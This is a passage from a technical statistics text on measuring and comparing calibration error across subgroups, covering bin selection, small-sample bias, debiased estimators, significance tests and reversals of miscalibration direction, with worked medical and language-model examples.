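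Roelofs and colleagues use the data to choose the number of bins. Their method, the monotonic sweep, starts with two equal-mass bins and increases the number by one until the observed frequency falls from one bin to the next. The analyst then goes back to the last number of bins that showed no fall. They reason that the true outcome frequency should rise with the score in any sensibly trained model, so a fall probably means that the bins have become small enough for chance to change the order of their frequencies. In the worked example, the frequencies rise through all five bins in both strata, so an analyst would go on to try six if two, three and four bins had also shown no fall.

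In the simulations based on real classifiers, the sweep had less bias than ECE with a fixed 15 bins. It also led to better choices among three recalibration methods. For each of the ten classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues compared the method chosen using ECE with the one chosen using a curve fitted to the data. The choices matched for seven classifiers with the sweep and for three with the standard ECE. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the sweep for all its measurements of language models.

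The sweep works less well for a score that is already calibrated. In one simulation of such a score, the best number of bins was four or fewer, and the sweep selected too many. Like isotonic regression, it also assumes that the true frequency never falls as the score rises, which may be false within a stratum. If an analyst runs the sweep separately in each stratum, it may select six bins in one and fifteen in the other, so that part of any difference between the two ECEs comes from the number of bins.

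Kängsepp and colleagues choose the number of bins by cross-validation. They prove that ECE is the average distance between the diagonal and a curve fitted by shifting every score by its bin's signed gap, so the number of bins can be tuned like any other setting of a fitted model. They compute the shifts on part of the data, apply them to the rest, and keep the number of bins whose shifted scores come closest to the outcomes there. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) cites a proposal to let the number of bins grow with the cube root of the sample size, the same rate that Dimitriadis and colleagues derived for the reliability diagram.

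In a comparison of two strata, fixing the rule for the number of bins in advance matters more than finding the ideal number. An analyst who tries several bin counts and reports the most favorable result can make either stratum look better calibrated.

### Errors that cancel within a bin

A bin's gap is an average of errors, so errors of opposite sign cancel, as they did among the comments scored above 0.1. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that binning can therefore only lower the population error, never raise it. For each bin,

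|average error| ≤ average |error|,

and adding up the bins gives the result. The two sides are equal only if the score errs in one direction throughout each bin.

The second Present bin in the worked example has a mean score and an observed frequency of 0.15, so its gap is zero. Suppose half of its 200 queries had scored 0.10 and half 0.20, and 15 queries in each half led to an invented answer. The score would be five points too low for the first half and five points too high for the second. Splitting the bin into these halves would reveal both errors and raise the stratum's ECE from 0.04 to 0.05.

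Kumar and colleagues show that for any fixed set of bins, one can construct a population in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In their construction, the score is far too low for half of each bin and far too high for the other half. Real calibration curves are presumably much smoother, but one can't confirm this from the binned data alone.

They also tested for the effect in a real model, an image classifier with 64% accuracy. After recalibrating it on 20,000 images, they used 5,000 others to set equal-mass bins and 25,000 more to measure the error. With 15 bins, the calibration error was about 0.02. With more bins, it was at least twice as high, a difference too large to be due to chance. Coarse bins may therefore account for some of the good calibration that papers report after recalibration.

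Finite samples also cause an error in the opposite direction, because chance scatter around the diagonal raises the ECE. The ECE of a real stratum can therefore be above or below the population error.

### Where the scores lie

Two strata can have the same calibration curve and very different ECEs. Suppose that in both strata a score is correct everywhere except at 0.8, where the true risk is 0.72. If 20% of Present cases but only 2% of Absent cases score 0.8, this error adds 0.016 to the ECE for Present cases and 0.0016 to the ECE for Absent cases. The Present stratum then looks worse calibrated, although each score corresponds to the same true risk in both strata.

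Rare outcomes also make the ECE small. If a model predicts half the true risk for every case in a stratum, the ECE is 0.20 when 40% of cases have the outcome but 0.005 when 1% do. The predictions are wrong by a factor of two in both strata, and the second error may be just as serious for a screening programme that decides how many patients to call in.

A stratum's ECE can't exceed the sum of its outcome rate and its mean score, because no bin's gap can exceed the sum of its observed frequency and its mean score. Readers therefore need the outcome rate to judge an ECE. If the outcome rate and mean score are both 1%, the ECE is at most 0.02, however bad the model is. The Absent stratum of the worked example also has an ECE of 0.02, but its upper bound is 0.40, so there the figure indicates fairly good calibration.

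### Constant scores and the Brier score

A constant score can have an ECE of zero, like the earlier model that gave all 100 patients a risk of 0.20. In a stratified check, a model can achieve this in each stratum by using only the stratifying feature. A model that assigned 0.352 to every Present query and 0.21 to every Absent one would match the outcome rates in the worked example exactly. Its ECE would be zero in both strata, and the predicted difference between them would equal the observed difference, but its scores would not distinguish one Present query from another.

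The Brier score exposes such a model. It is the mean squared difference between score and outcome,

Brier = (1/n)·Σ (Sᵢ − Yᵢ)²,

so lower is better, and it charges a score both for miscalibration and for failing to separate cases. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* gives an example with two equally common kinds of case, whose risks are 0.9 and 0.1. A score of 0.5 for everyone is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25. A score that knew the true risks would have 0.09.

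Ghosh and colleagues found a milder form of this in language models. They compared the confidence that Qwen2.5 models stated in words with the agreement among ten answers to the same question, after converting both to probabilities of being right. Verbal confidence had the better ECE (0.033 against 0.068 with ten bins) but the worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147), so someone choosing by ECE would have picked the less useful signal. The models were right on 28% of the questions, and the calibrated verbal confidence stayed near that rate, never rising above 0.50 in nine of the ten combinations of model and task. Guessing 28% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.202, so verbal confidence provided some information, but much less than agreement did.

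ECE and the Brier score also disagree in a multilingual study of language models, though the cause is less clear there. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of 15 languages and compared the probability a model gave its chosen answer with how often that answer was right. For LLaMA3, a model from Meta, the ECE was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in the other languages. English was far better calibrated whether the study used 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 equal-width bins, and with ten or more bins the average ECE for the other languages stayed between 22.8% and 23.3%.

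Chinese was the exception, where LLaMA3 had its worst ECE, 41.9%, but its second-best Brier score outside English, 0.196. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a collapse in ability. The model answered 23.1% of the Chinese questions correctly, less than the 25% expected from guessing, with an average confidence of 23.2%. In their account, the Brier score rewards low confidence in answers that are mostly wrong, while ECE measures the mismatch within each bin.

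The published numbers don't fit that account if the study used the usual ECE, which weights each bin by its number of cases. The ECE can't exceed the mean absolute difference between score and outcome, which is about 36% when calculated from the study's average confidence for right and wrong answers. The square of the ECE also can't exceed the Brier score, but for another model, Mistral, in Bengali, the ECE is 0.497, whose square is 0.247, and the Brier score is 0.117. The study may have averaged the bins without weighting them, so that a few high-confidence mistakes counted as much as hundreds of low-confidence answers. The advantage of English doesn't depend on the weighting, since LLaMA3's Brier score was also better in English, at 0.176 against an average of 0.230. But the standard ECE may not be as stable when the number of bins changes.

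Checking that the squared ECE is no larger than the Brier score takes a few seconds, and it is worth doing for any paper that reports both.

### What to report beside ECE

Lane's review lists 82 measures of calibration, but a handful of familiar ones cover most of what the ECE leaves out. For the worked example they are as follows. (The last four rows treat every query as if it had its bin's mean score.)

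| Measure | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, five equal-mass bins | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| Mean signed gap | −0.008 | +0.020 |
| Largest gap | −0.08 | +0.05 |
| Calibration intercept | −0.05 | +0.16 |
| Calibration slope | 0.85 | 1.04 |
| Brier score | 0.171 | 0.130 |
| Brier score of a constant at the stratum's outcome rate | 0.228 | 0.166 |

Unlike expected calibration error, the mean signed gap shows whether a stratum's average predicted risk is too high or too low, and by how much. Subtracting one stratum's gap from another's gives the error in the predicted difference between them. Here the model predicts a difference of 0.36 − 0.19 = 0.17, and the observed difference is 0.352 − 0.21 = 0.142, so the error is 0.028.

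The largest gap in any bin, which many papers call the maximum calibration error, can reveal a serious error that the average hides. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* suggests it for risk-averse applications. It is safer with equal-mass bins, because with equal-width bins the largest gap often belongs to a bin with few cases, like the one that held a single comment. Even with equal-mass bins, it is the most extreme of several noisy numbers, so it should be reported with that bin's error bar.

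The intercept and slope describe the shape of the error, and fitting them to individual cases requires no bins. The Present slope of 0.85 means that the scores are too extreme, which matches the diagram, where the lowest scores were too low and the highest too high. The Absent slope is close to 1 and the intercept is positive, so the scores in that stratum are generally too low. From the ECEs of 0.04 and 0.02 alone, a reader could conclude only that both strata have the same problem and one has twice as much of it.

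The Brier score needs a baseline, because it too falls when the outcome is rare. The model is slightly more informative in the Present stratum, where it improves on a constant guess by 25%, than in the Absent stratum, where it improves by 22%, even though its Brier score is worse in the Present stratum (0.171 versus 0.130). The Brier score alone also detects miscalibration poorly. In the Present stratum, the squared gaps make up only 0.002 of the 0.171, and the rest would remain even if the mean prediction matched the observed rate in every bin.

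## Why small strata look worse calibrated than large ones

Chance scatter raises the ECE of any finite sample, and raises it more in small strata. Raw ECEs therefore tend to make a small stratum look worse calibrated than a large one, even if the score is equally well calibrated in both.

### The noise floor

Take a bin of n_b cases in which the score is correct, so that each case has the outcome with probability p. The observed frequency varies around p with standard deviation

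σ = √(p(1−p)/n_b),

and the gap is approximately normal with mean zero. Its average size, however, is not zero:

E|gap| = 2·∫₀^∞ x·e^(−x²/(2σ²))/(σ√(2π)) dx = σ·√(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ.

The noise floor of a stratum, the ECE that a perfectly calibrated score would show on average, is the mean of these values over its bins. With K equal-mass bins, n_b is n/K, so

noise floor ≈ 0.8·√(K/n)·(mean of √(p(1−p)) over the bins).

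Even a perfectly calibrated score shows some measured calibration error because of sampling noise. This floor halves when the number of cases quadruples and doubles when the number of bins quadruples. It is also proportional to √(p(1−p)), where p is the outcome rate. That factor is 0.5 when p is 0.5 but only 0.14 when p is 0.02.

In the worked example, each bin holds 200 queries, and the formula gives a noise floor of 0.022 for the Present stratum and 0.018 for the Absent one. The Absent ECE of 0.020 is close to what a perfectly calibrated score would produce, so it is no evidence of miscalibration. The Present ECE of 0.040 is nearly twice its floor. If the Present stratum had held 100 queries instead of 1,000, with the same spread of scores, its floor would have been 0.069, and even a perfectly calibrated score would usually have had an ECE above 0.040.

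### Why the bias is worst for good scores

The floor applies to bins with no true error. For a bin whose true signed gap is μ, Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, use the mean of a folded normal distribution, which is what remains of a normal distribution when its negative values lose their sign:

E|gap| ≈ σ·√(2/π)·e^(−μ²/(2σ²)) + μ·[1 − 2Φ(−μ/σ)].

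Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Their σ also includes the spread of scores within the bin, which matters little if the bin is narrow. When μ is zero, the second term vanishes and the first is the noise floor. The excess over the true gap is 0.80σ in that case, 0.17σ when the true gap equals σ, and 0.02σ when it equals 2σ.

If the true gap is large and positive, chance errors raise or lower the observed gap and average out. Chance errors in both directions count as miscalibration when the true gap is zero. In a bin of 200 cases with an outcome frequency near 0.5, chance increases the average size of the observed gap by 0.028 when the true gap is zero, but by less than 0.003 when it is 0.05.

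Gruber and Buettner prove that their approximation to the expected ECE falls as the sample grows, and that it falls faster when the true error is small. A recalibrated score has a smaller true error, so the estimate of its error is more biased. In their experiments with image classifiers, common measures of calibration error often understated the improvement from recalibration when the test set was small, sometimes so much that recalibration seemed harmful.

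### The bias in real data

Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, measured the effect with data from GUSTO-I, a trial in patients with heart attacks. They fitted a model of 30-day mortality to 8,830 patients and tested it on random samples from 32,000 others. Over 100 repetitions, the integrated calibration index, the counterpart of ECE for a smoothed calibration curve, averaged 0.0130 in samples of 500, 0.0071 in samples of 2,000 and 0.0044 in the full 32,000. The model and the pool of test patients stayed the same within each repetition, so the fall reflects bias. The noise floor for 500 patients was 0.0120, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.0130 measured at that sample size.

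A second model, fitted to only 500 patients, was actually miscalibrated. Its index fell much less than the good model's, from 0.0194 to 0.0159. So the good model tested on 500 patients looked almost as miscalibrated as the poor model tested on 32,000.

The bias was also modest in *The Confidence Trap* (Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma, 2026), a study of language models. It compares the probability that a model gives to "he" or "she" in a sentence with people's judgements of which pronoun the stereotype favours. For one model, DeepSeek-8B, Sabir and colleagues drew subsets of several sizes from 771 sentences, with 100 subsets of each size. The mean ECE fell from 0.263 with 50 sentences to 0.240 with 500. The folded-normal formula predicts only a small excess when the true error is this large.

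Random variation was the bigger problem there. The standard deviation of the ECE was 0.038 with 50 sentences, so the ECEs of two strata of that size with identical calibration could easily differ by 0.05. With 500 sentences it was 0.008, but this understates the variation between independent samples, because two subsets of 500 drawn from the same 771 sentences have about two-thirds of their sentences in common.

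*Towards Unraveling Calibration Biases in Medical Image Analysis* (Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues, 2023) shows how the bias can affect a comparison between patient groups. The researchers trained a neural network to recognise malignant skin lesions in a Brazilian collection of photographs with about 20 light-skinned cases for every dark-skinned one. Over 25 training runs, the network ranked lesions about equally well in both groups, but several calibration measures were significantly worse for dark-skinned patients. When the researchers cut the light-skinned test set to the size of the dark-skinned one, the differences disappeared.

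This could also have happened because smaller samples make any difference, including a real one, harder to detect. But two further results point to bias. First, the measures for light-skinned patients were worse on a reduced version of their test set than on the full set. Second, the researchers created a million artificial cases with known probabilities and compared ECE in full test sets with ECE in random subsets one-tenth the size. For a perfectly calibrated score, ECE was clearly higher in the smaller sets, and the difference shrank as the researchers made the score worse.

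The evidence supports the conclusion that sample size alone could have produced the original differences, which is weaker than Ricci Lara and colleagues' claim that they are spurious. Only about 70 photographs in the whole collection show dark skin, and the 25 runs reuse the same patients, so the data could not rule out a real difference of moderate size.

### Matching sizes and simulating outcomes

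Subsampling is the simplest remedy. The analyst repeatedly draws as many cases from the larger stratum as the smaller one contains, several hundred times in all, and computes the ECE of each draw with the same number of bins. The analyst then compares the smaller stratum's ECE with the resulting range. This wastes data, leaves both ECEs inflated, and doesn't fully equalise the bias, because the floor depends on the outcome rate as well as the size. For example, the Present and Absent strata have different floors even though both contain 1,000 queries.

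Simulating outcomes uses all the data and gives each stratum its own baseline. The analyst draws artificial outcomes from the scores, as for Bröcker and Smith's consistency bars, but then computes the ECE of the whole stratum, using the same bins as before. The analyst repeats this at least 1,000 times.

The average of the simulated ECEs is the noise floor. The share of them at or above the observed ECE is a p-value for the hypothesis that the score is calibrated in that stratum.

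For the worked example, a normal approximation to this simulation gives a p-value of about 0.02 for Present and 0.38 for Absent. These p-values don't establish that the score is worse calibrated in Present than in Absent. If the score were calibrated in both strata, the two ECEs would differ by 0.02 or more in about 6% of samples. The evidence that the score is miscalibrated in Present is therefore stronger than the evidence that its calibration differs between the strata.

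### Debiased estimators

Debiased estimators try to remove the noise from the measure itself. This is easiest for the version of ECE that squares the gaps, because the expected squared gap is exactly μ² + σ². The estimator that Kumar and colleagues recommend, which comes from meteorology, subtracts an estimate of σ² from each bin's squared gap:

Σ (n_b/n)·[(o_b − p_b)² − o_b(1−o_b)/(n_b−1)].

The square root of the result is comparable with an ordinary root-mean-square error. A negative result means the gaps are smaller than chance alone would usually produce, and the analyst can report it as zero. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows with the square root of the number of bins for this estimator, but in proportion to the number of bins for the uncorrected one. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, this estimator had less bias than their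 monotonic sweep when the score was perfectly calibrated, but the sweep did better on realistic, miscalibrated models.

No such exact correction exists for absolute gaps. Subtracting the noise floor goes too far, because bins with a large true gap have almost no bias. Sadatsafavi and colleagues instead look for the true errors that would have produced the observed ones on average. Their "global inversion" multiplies all the observed gaps by a single factor k between 0 and 1, puts the shrunken gaps into the folded-normal formula, and adjusts k until the formula returns the observed average. If the observed average is below the noise floor, k is zero. They designed the method for smoothed curves, but the same calculation works with bins:

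| Measure | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| Noise floor | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| ECE after global inversion | 0.034 | 0.007 |
| Root-mean-square gap | 0.048 | 0.027 |
| Root-mean-square gap, debiased | 0.038 | 0.008 |

Both corrections change the Present figure slightly and remove most of the Absent one, but some bias remains. For the good GUSTO-I model, global inversion lowered the average index in samples of 500 from 0.0130 to 0.0067, still well above the roughly 0.004 in the full set. In simulations with miscalibrated models, global inversion reduced the bias but hardly changed the typical size of the error, and with one of three smoothing methods it made that error 10% larger.

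These corrections assume that the bins are sound, and tied scores can break that assumption. Some recalibration methods give many cases the same score, and equal-mass binning then splits those cases across bins. If the software keeps tied cases in file order and cases with the outcome come first in the file, one bin fills with outcomes and the next has hardly any. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), a study of programs that detect faked media, reports that this problem is worst in small subgroups. After a correction for ties, the measured error fell by a factor of two to four in every subgroup. Putting all tied cases in the same bin avoids the problem.

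### Intervals for the difference between two strata

A bootstrap interval shows how precisely the data estimate the difference in ECE between two strata. The analyst resamples each stratum's cases with replacement, recomputes both ECEs and their difference, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The usual 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these differences.

That interval is unreliable for raw ECE because resampling adds noise to gaps that are already noisy. This inflates the resampled ECEs, especially in the smaller stratum, which shifts the interval for the difference. Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that the interval for a single stratum can never contain zero, even if the score is perfectly calibrated. They suggest applying the bias correction inside every bootstrap sample, but they have not yet tested how often the resulting intervals contain the true value.

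A pivotal interval is another option. It runs from 2d − q₂ to 2d − q₁, where d is the observed difference and q₁ and q₂ are the two percentiles, which moves the interval in the direction opposite to the shift. The deepfake study used pivotal intervals and resampled whole identities, meaning all the items that show one person. Its 70 identities were too few to detect subgroup differences of the size that remained after the correction for ties. For the squared version of ECE, *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an interval from the debiased estimator. In its experiments, this interval was valid and had more power than those based on resampling.

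The mean signed gap avoids these difficulties because positive and negative chance errors cancel out, which leaves the average unbiased in a stratum of any size. In the worked example, the error of 0.028 in the predicted difference between the strata has a standard error of 0.017, which gives a 95% interval from −0.005 to 0.061. An analyst who mainly wants to know whether a predicted difference is real can use this interval instead of ECE.

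### Why shuffling the stratum labels tests something else

A permutation test comparing two ECEs may reject even when the score is perfectly calibrated in both strata, if the strata differ greatly in risk. The analyst shuffles the Present and Absent labels among the cases many times and counts how often the shuffled difference is as large as the real one. Shuffling turns both strata into random draws from the pooled data, with the same scores, outcome rates and calibration, so the null hypothesis is that the strata are alike in every respect.

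DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, explain the problem using the difference between two averages. If the groups differ in both variance and size, shuffling cases between them gives that difference the wrong spread. The same happens with signed gaps. Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated in two groups, one with 100 cases that all score 0.5 and the other with 1,900 cases that all score 0.02. The difference between their mean signed gaps has a standard deviation of 0.050, nearly all of it from the small group. After shuffling, the small group consists mostly of low-risk cases, and the standard deviation is only 0.018. A test meant to raise a false alarm in 5% of samples would therefore do so in about 48%.

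The remedy is to studentize the difference by dividing it by its standard error, which is recomputed after every shuffle. In large samples, the shuffled and real values then have the same distribution when the true averages are equal. *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013) shows that this works for a wide range of statistics. Studentizing corrects only the spread, so raw ECE would still have a larger bias in the smaller stratum. The studentized test is therefore better suited to signed gaps.

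To test whether equal scores carry equal risk in both strata, the analyst can shuffle labels only among cases with nearly equal scores, which preserves each stratum's score distribution. In *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity*, DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues (2023) instead use smoothing to estimate each group's outcome frequency at several fixed scores, then test whether the two frequencies are equal at each score. Their standard errors account for users with several records, whereas tests that assume independent data do not.

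### Checking many features

An analyst who tests 20 independent features at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the score is calibrated everywhere. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a p-value must be below 0.0025 to be significant. The Holm–Bonferroni procedure gives the same protection and finds more real errors. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Present stratum's p-value of 0.02 would not be significant under either correction if its feature were one of 20.

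Combining features multiplies the number of tests. Twenty yes-or-no features form 190 pairs, and each pair defines four subgroups, which makes 760 subgroups. *meval*, a software toolbox for testing medical imaging models (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), lets the user set a minimum subgroup size and a maximum number of features to combine. It reduces the number of tests by comparing each subgroup with one complementary group instead of every other subgroup, and it applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. The complementary group reverses every defining feature, so the toolbox compares women under 25 with people who are neither female nor under 25, which leaves out older women and younger men.

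No correction works if the analyst tests only the strata that looked worst in the results. Ranking strata by raw ECE adds to the problem, because the smallest strata have the highest noise floors and so tend to rank as the worst calibrated. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) avoids the problem by choosing subgroups in one sample and testing them in another, with confidence intervals that hold for all the subgroups at once.

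Splitting the data and correcting for multiple tests both reduce the chance of finding a real error, which is already low in small strata. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a single test at the 5% level, using the squared version of ECE and scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. With fewer than 500 cases, they could reliably detect only errors above ten percentage points, and detecting an error of two points took more than 10,000 cases. A stratum of a few hundred cases that passes the test could therefore be miscalibrated by several percentage points.

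## When the direction of miscalibration reverses between strata

A reversal occurs when a score underpredicts in one stratum and overpredicts in another. Reversals are common, mostly because a score that is calibrated overall can be wrong in one stratum only if an opposite error in another offsets it.

### Why the errors cancel

Let w_g(s) be stratum g's share of the cases with score s, and let

d_g(s) = P(Y=1 | S=s, G=g) − s

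be the signed gap in that stratum. The outcome frequency among all cases with score s is the weighted average of the frequencies in the strata:

P(Y=1 | S=s) = Σ w_g(s)·P(Y=1 | S=s, G=g).

The shares add up to 1, so subtracting s from the left side is the same as subtracting it from every frequency on the right. This gives

P(Y=1 | S=s) − s = Σ w_g(s)·d_g(s).

If the score is calibrated overall at s, the left side is zero, and the weighted gaps must sum to zero. When there are only two strata and Present cases have share w, it follows that

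d_Absent(s) = −[w/(1−w)]·d_Present(s).

The two gaps are either both zero or opposite in sign. If they are opposite, the stratum with fewer cases at that score has the larger gap. For example, if one in five cases at that score is Present, the Present gap is four times the size of the Absent gap.

Suppose that a score of 0.30 is calibrated overall, that 2% of the cases with that score have some feature, and that 40% of the cases with the feature have the outcome. The gap is then 0.10 in the Present stratum but only −0.10 × 0.02/0.98, or about −0.002, in the Absent stratum, where 29.8% of cases have the outcome. An analyst would need about 190,000 Absent cases at that score for a 95% interval to exclude 30%, but only about 90 Present cases. In practice, therefore, this reversal would look like an error in the Present stratum alone, and the pooled reliability diagram would show no error.

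The formula uses each stratum's share of the cases at a given score. A feature present in 2% of all cases might be present in half of those that score above 0.8, where the two gaps would have to be equally large.

The identity also holds for averages over all scores. The overall mean signed gap is the sum of the strata's mean signed gaps, each weighted by the stratum's share of all cases. An ordinary logistic regression with an intercept predicts exactly as many outcomes as occurred in its training data, so the weighted mean gaps in that data always sum to zero. Recalibrating a score on pooled data has a similar effect on new cases from the same population, which is one reason reversals are so common.

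Recalibration can turn errors that have the same sign in every subgroup into errors with opposite signs. Kelly and Smyth's income model was originally overconfident at all ages, with a calibration error of 20.67% whether they measured it by score or by age. They prove that the two measures must agree when a model errs in the same direction throughout. Recalibration removed the error that all ages shared, which more than halved the error by age. The differences between ages remained, so the model was still overconfident for the middle-aged but became underconfident for everyone else.

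### Fifty men and fifty women

In the population of 50 men and 50 women from *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, the errors cancel completely. The model gives each patient a risk of either 0.8 or 0.2.

| Group | Score | Patients | True risk | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.8 | 10 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Men | 0.2 | 40 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Women | 0.8 | 40 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
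| Women | 0.2 | 10 | 0.6 | +0.4 |

Of the 50 patients who score 0.8, 4 men and 36 women can be expected to have the outcome, which is exactly 80%. Of the 50 who score 0.2, 4 men and 6 women can, which is exactly 20%. The pooled ECE is zero. Within each sex, however, it is

(10 × 0.4 + 40 × 0.1)/50 = 0.16.

The model overpredicts for men, predicting 16 outcomes when their true risks add up to 8, and underpredicts for women, predicting 34 when theirs add up to 42. At each score, the gap between predicted and true risk is four times as large for the sex with fewer patients, which follows from the identity.

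Suppose doctors treat every patient with a predicted risk above 0.5. The paper shows that following a score is better than treating nobody exactly when the outcome rate among the treated patients is above the threshold, and better than treating everybody exactly when the rate among the untreated patients is below it. In the whole population the score meets both conditions, since 80% of the treated patients and 20% of the untreated patients have the outcome. But only 40% of the treated men have the outcome, so it would be better to treat no men. And 60% of the untreated women have the outcome, so it would be better to treat every woman.

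At a threshold of 0.5, net benefit is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, divided by the number of patients. Following the score gives (40 − 10)/100 = 0.30. Treating all the women and none of the men gives (42 − 8)/100 = 0.34. A rule that uses only the patient's sex therefore has a higher net benefit than a score that is perfectly calibrated overall.

### Three patterns in the diagram

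In the simplest pattern, one stratum's curve lies above the diagonal at every score and the other's lies below it, with the two roughly parallel. A model that leaves out a feature which raises the risk tends to produce this pattern. For example, a score of 0.2 might mean a risk of 0.25 with the feature and 0.15 without it, while a score of 0.5 might mean 0.57 with it and 0.43 without it.

A curve can also cross the diagonal inside a stratum. Suppose a score underpredicts for Present cases below 0.4 and overpredicts for those above 0.4. These errors can cancel, so the stratum's predicted and observed totals agree and its mean signed gap is zero. If the score is calibrated overall, the Absent gap has the opposite sign on each side of 0.4, so the Absent curve must cross the diagonal there in the other direction. Comparing totals would then show no error in either stratum, even though Present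 and Absent cases with the same score would have different risks at almost every score. If Present cases are rare, the Absent curve stays so close to the diagonal that its crossing won't be visible.

When the slopes differ, the distance between the calibration curves changes with the score. Both curves might start on the diagonal and then move to opposite sides of it, so that low scores are accurate in both strata while high scores are too low in one and too high in the other. Different slopes often make a curve cross the diagonal, but curves can also cross it when the slopes are equal. For example, the curves for two strata with a slope of 0.8 might both cross at 0.5. Their errors would then have the same sign at every score, so the direction of miscalibration would not reverse between the strata.

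### A regression that separates the patterns

Let Z be 1 for Present cases and 0 for Absent ones. The regression extends the one that gives the calibration intercept and slope:

logit P(Y=1) = a + b·logit(S) + c·Z + d·Z·logit(S).

The Absent stratum has intercept a and slope b, and the Present stratum has intercept a + c and slope b + d.

| Pattern | Coefficients |
|---|---|
| No general shift or wrong spread in either stratum | a = 0, b = 1, c = 0, d = 0 |
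| Constant shift in opposite directions | b = 1, d = 0, with a and a + c of opposite sign |
| Present curve crosses the diagonal | b + d differs from 1, and the crossing point lies within the range of the scores |
| Slopes differ | d is not 0 |

The Present curve crosses the diagonal at the score whose log-odds are (a + c)/(1 − b − d).

It makes sense to look at d first, because if d is not zero, the difference in level between the strata is c + d·logit(S), which changes with the score. The coefficient c is the difference at a score of 0.5. For a rare outcome, hardly any case scores that high, so c is an extrapolation. The analyst can avoid this by subtracting the log-odds of a typical score from logit(S) before fitting, so that c is the difference at that score.

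For the 50 men and 50 women, with Z = 1 for women, the coefficients are a = −1.30, b = 0.65, c = 2.60 and d = 0. The sexes differ in level but have the same slope, 0.65, even though the pooled slope is exactly 1. The patients who score 0.2 are mostly men and those who score 0.8 are mostly women, so part of the pooled rise in risk between the two scores is due to sex. Within each sex, the risk rises less steeply and the scores are too extreme. Checking only the pooled slope would miss this error too.

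For the worked example's 2,000 queries, the regression gives a = 0.20, b = 1.04, c = −0.30 and d = −0.18. The standard error of d is about 0.10, so the slopes could well be equal. The fitted Present curve crosses the diagonal once, at a score of about 0.33, but the points in the reliability diagram cross it three times. A line in log-odds can cross the diagonal only once, so the regression can complement the diagram but not replace it.

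### What counts as evidence of a reversal

A significant value of c or d shows that calibration differs between the strata, but not that the direction reverses. If the signed gap is +0.06 in one stratum and zero in the other, a large enough sample will make the difference significant, but the score isn't too high in either stratum. Evidence of a reversal requires both gaps to differ from zero and have opposite signs.

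Medical statisticians make a similar distinction when they compare a treatment's effects across subgroups. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* calls an interaction quantitative when the treatment helps every subgroup but to different degrees, and qualitative when it helps one subgroup but is ineffective or harmful in another. A reversal in the direction of miscalibration is like a qualitative interaction in which the treatment helps one subgroup and harms another.

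*Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters* (Miller, Molinari and Stoye, 2024) gives a simple formal test of the null hypothesis that two quantities do not have opposite signs. When the two estimates come from separate cases, the test rejects at the 5% level if the estimates have opposite signs and each is more than 1.64 standard errors from zero. For two groups, this is equivalent to Gail and Simon's 1985 test, which *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions* (2020) describes as the most widely used procedure for this problem.

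The cutoff is 1.64 instead of the usual 1.96 because a false rejection requires a sampling error in one particular direction. Suppose the true gap is zero in one stratum and large and positive in the other. The second estimate will almost certainly be positive, so the test can reject only if the first estimate falls more than 1.64 standard errors below zero, which happens in 5% of samples. When both true gaps are zero, the test rejects in only 0.5% of samples. It also has little power to detect small reversals, so a failure to reject is weak evidence that the true gaps have the same sign.

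In the worked example, the mean signed gaps of −0.008 (Present) and +0.020 (Absent) have opposite signs, but they are only 0.6 and 1.8 standard errors from zero, so they are not good evidence of a reversal. The analyst can apply the same test to the two calibration intercepts, or to the gaps within one range of scores. Using a range is better if the calibration curves cross the diagonal, because the average gap over all scores might then be near zero in both strata. The analyst should choose the range before looking at the outcomes.

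All this assumes that the score was fixed before anyone collected the test data. If an analyst fits a logistic regression and checks it on the same patients, the total number of predicted outcomes equals the total observed. With two strata, an excess in one must then come with an equal shortfall in the other, so opposite signs are not evidence of a reversal. The two estimates are perfectly negatively correlated. Miller and colleagues show that the cutoff rises towards 1.96 as the correlation approaches −1, so the test for a reversal becomes, in effect, an ordinary test for a difference.

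### Stroke patients in Israel

*Same Hospital, Different Outcome* (Ryder, Badarny and colleagues, 2026) has this problem. It compared Jewish and Arab stroke patients treated at one hospital in northern Israel. The researchers fitted a model to 487 patients to predict death in hospital from age, sex, stroke severity and C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation. The model had no term for population group.

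The score predicted 25.4 deaths among Jewish patients, and 31 died, an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.22 (95% interval 0.86 to 1.73). Among Arab patients it predicted 15.6 deaths, and 10 died, a ratio of 0.64 (0.35 to 1.19). The calibration slopes were 0.92 and 1.08 and did not differ detectably (p = 0.75), but both estimates were imprecise. With a common slope, the odds of death at the same predicted risk were about twice as high for Jewish patients as for Arab patients (difference in log-odds 0.73, 0.01 to 1.53, p = 0.048).

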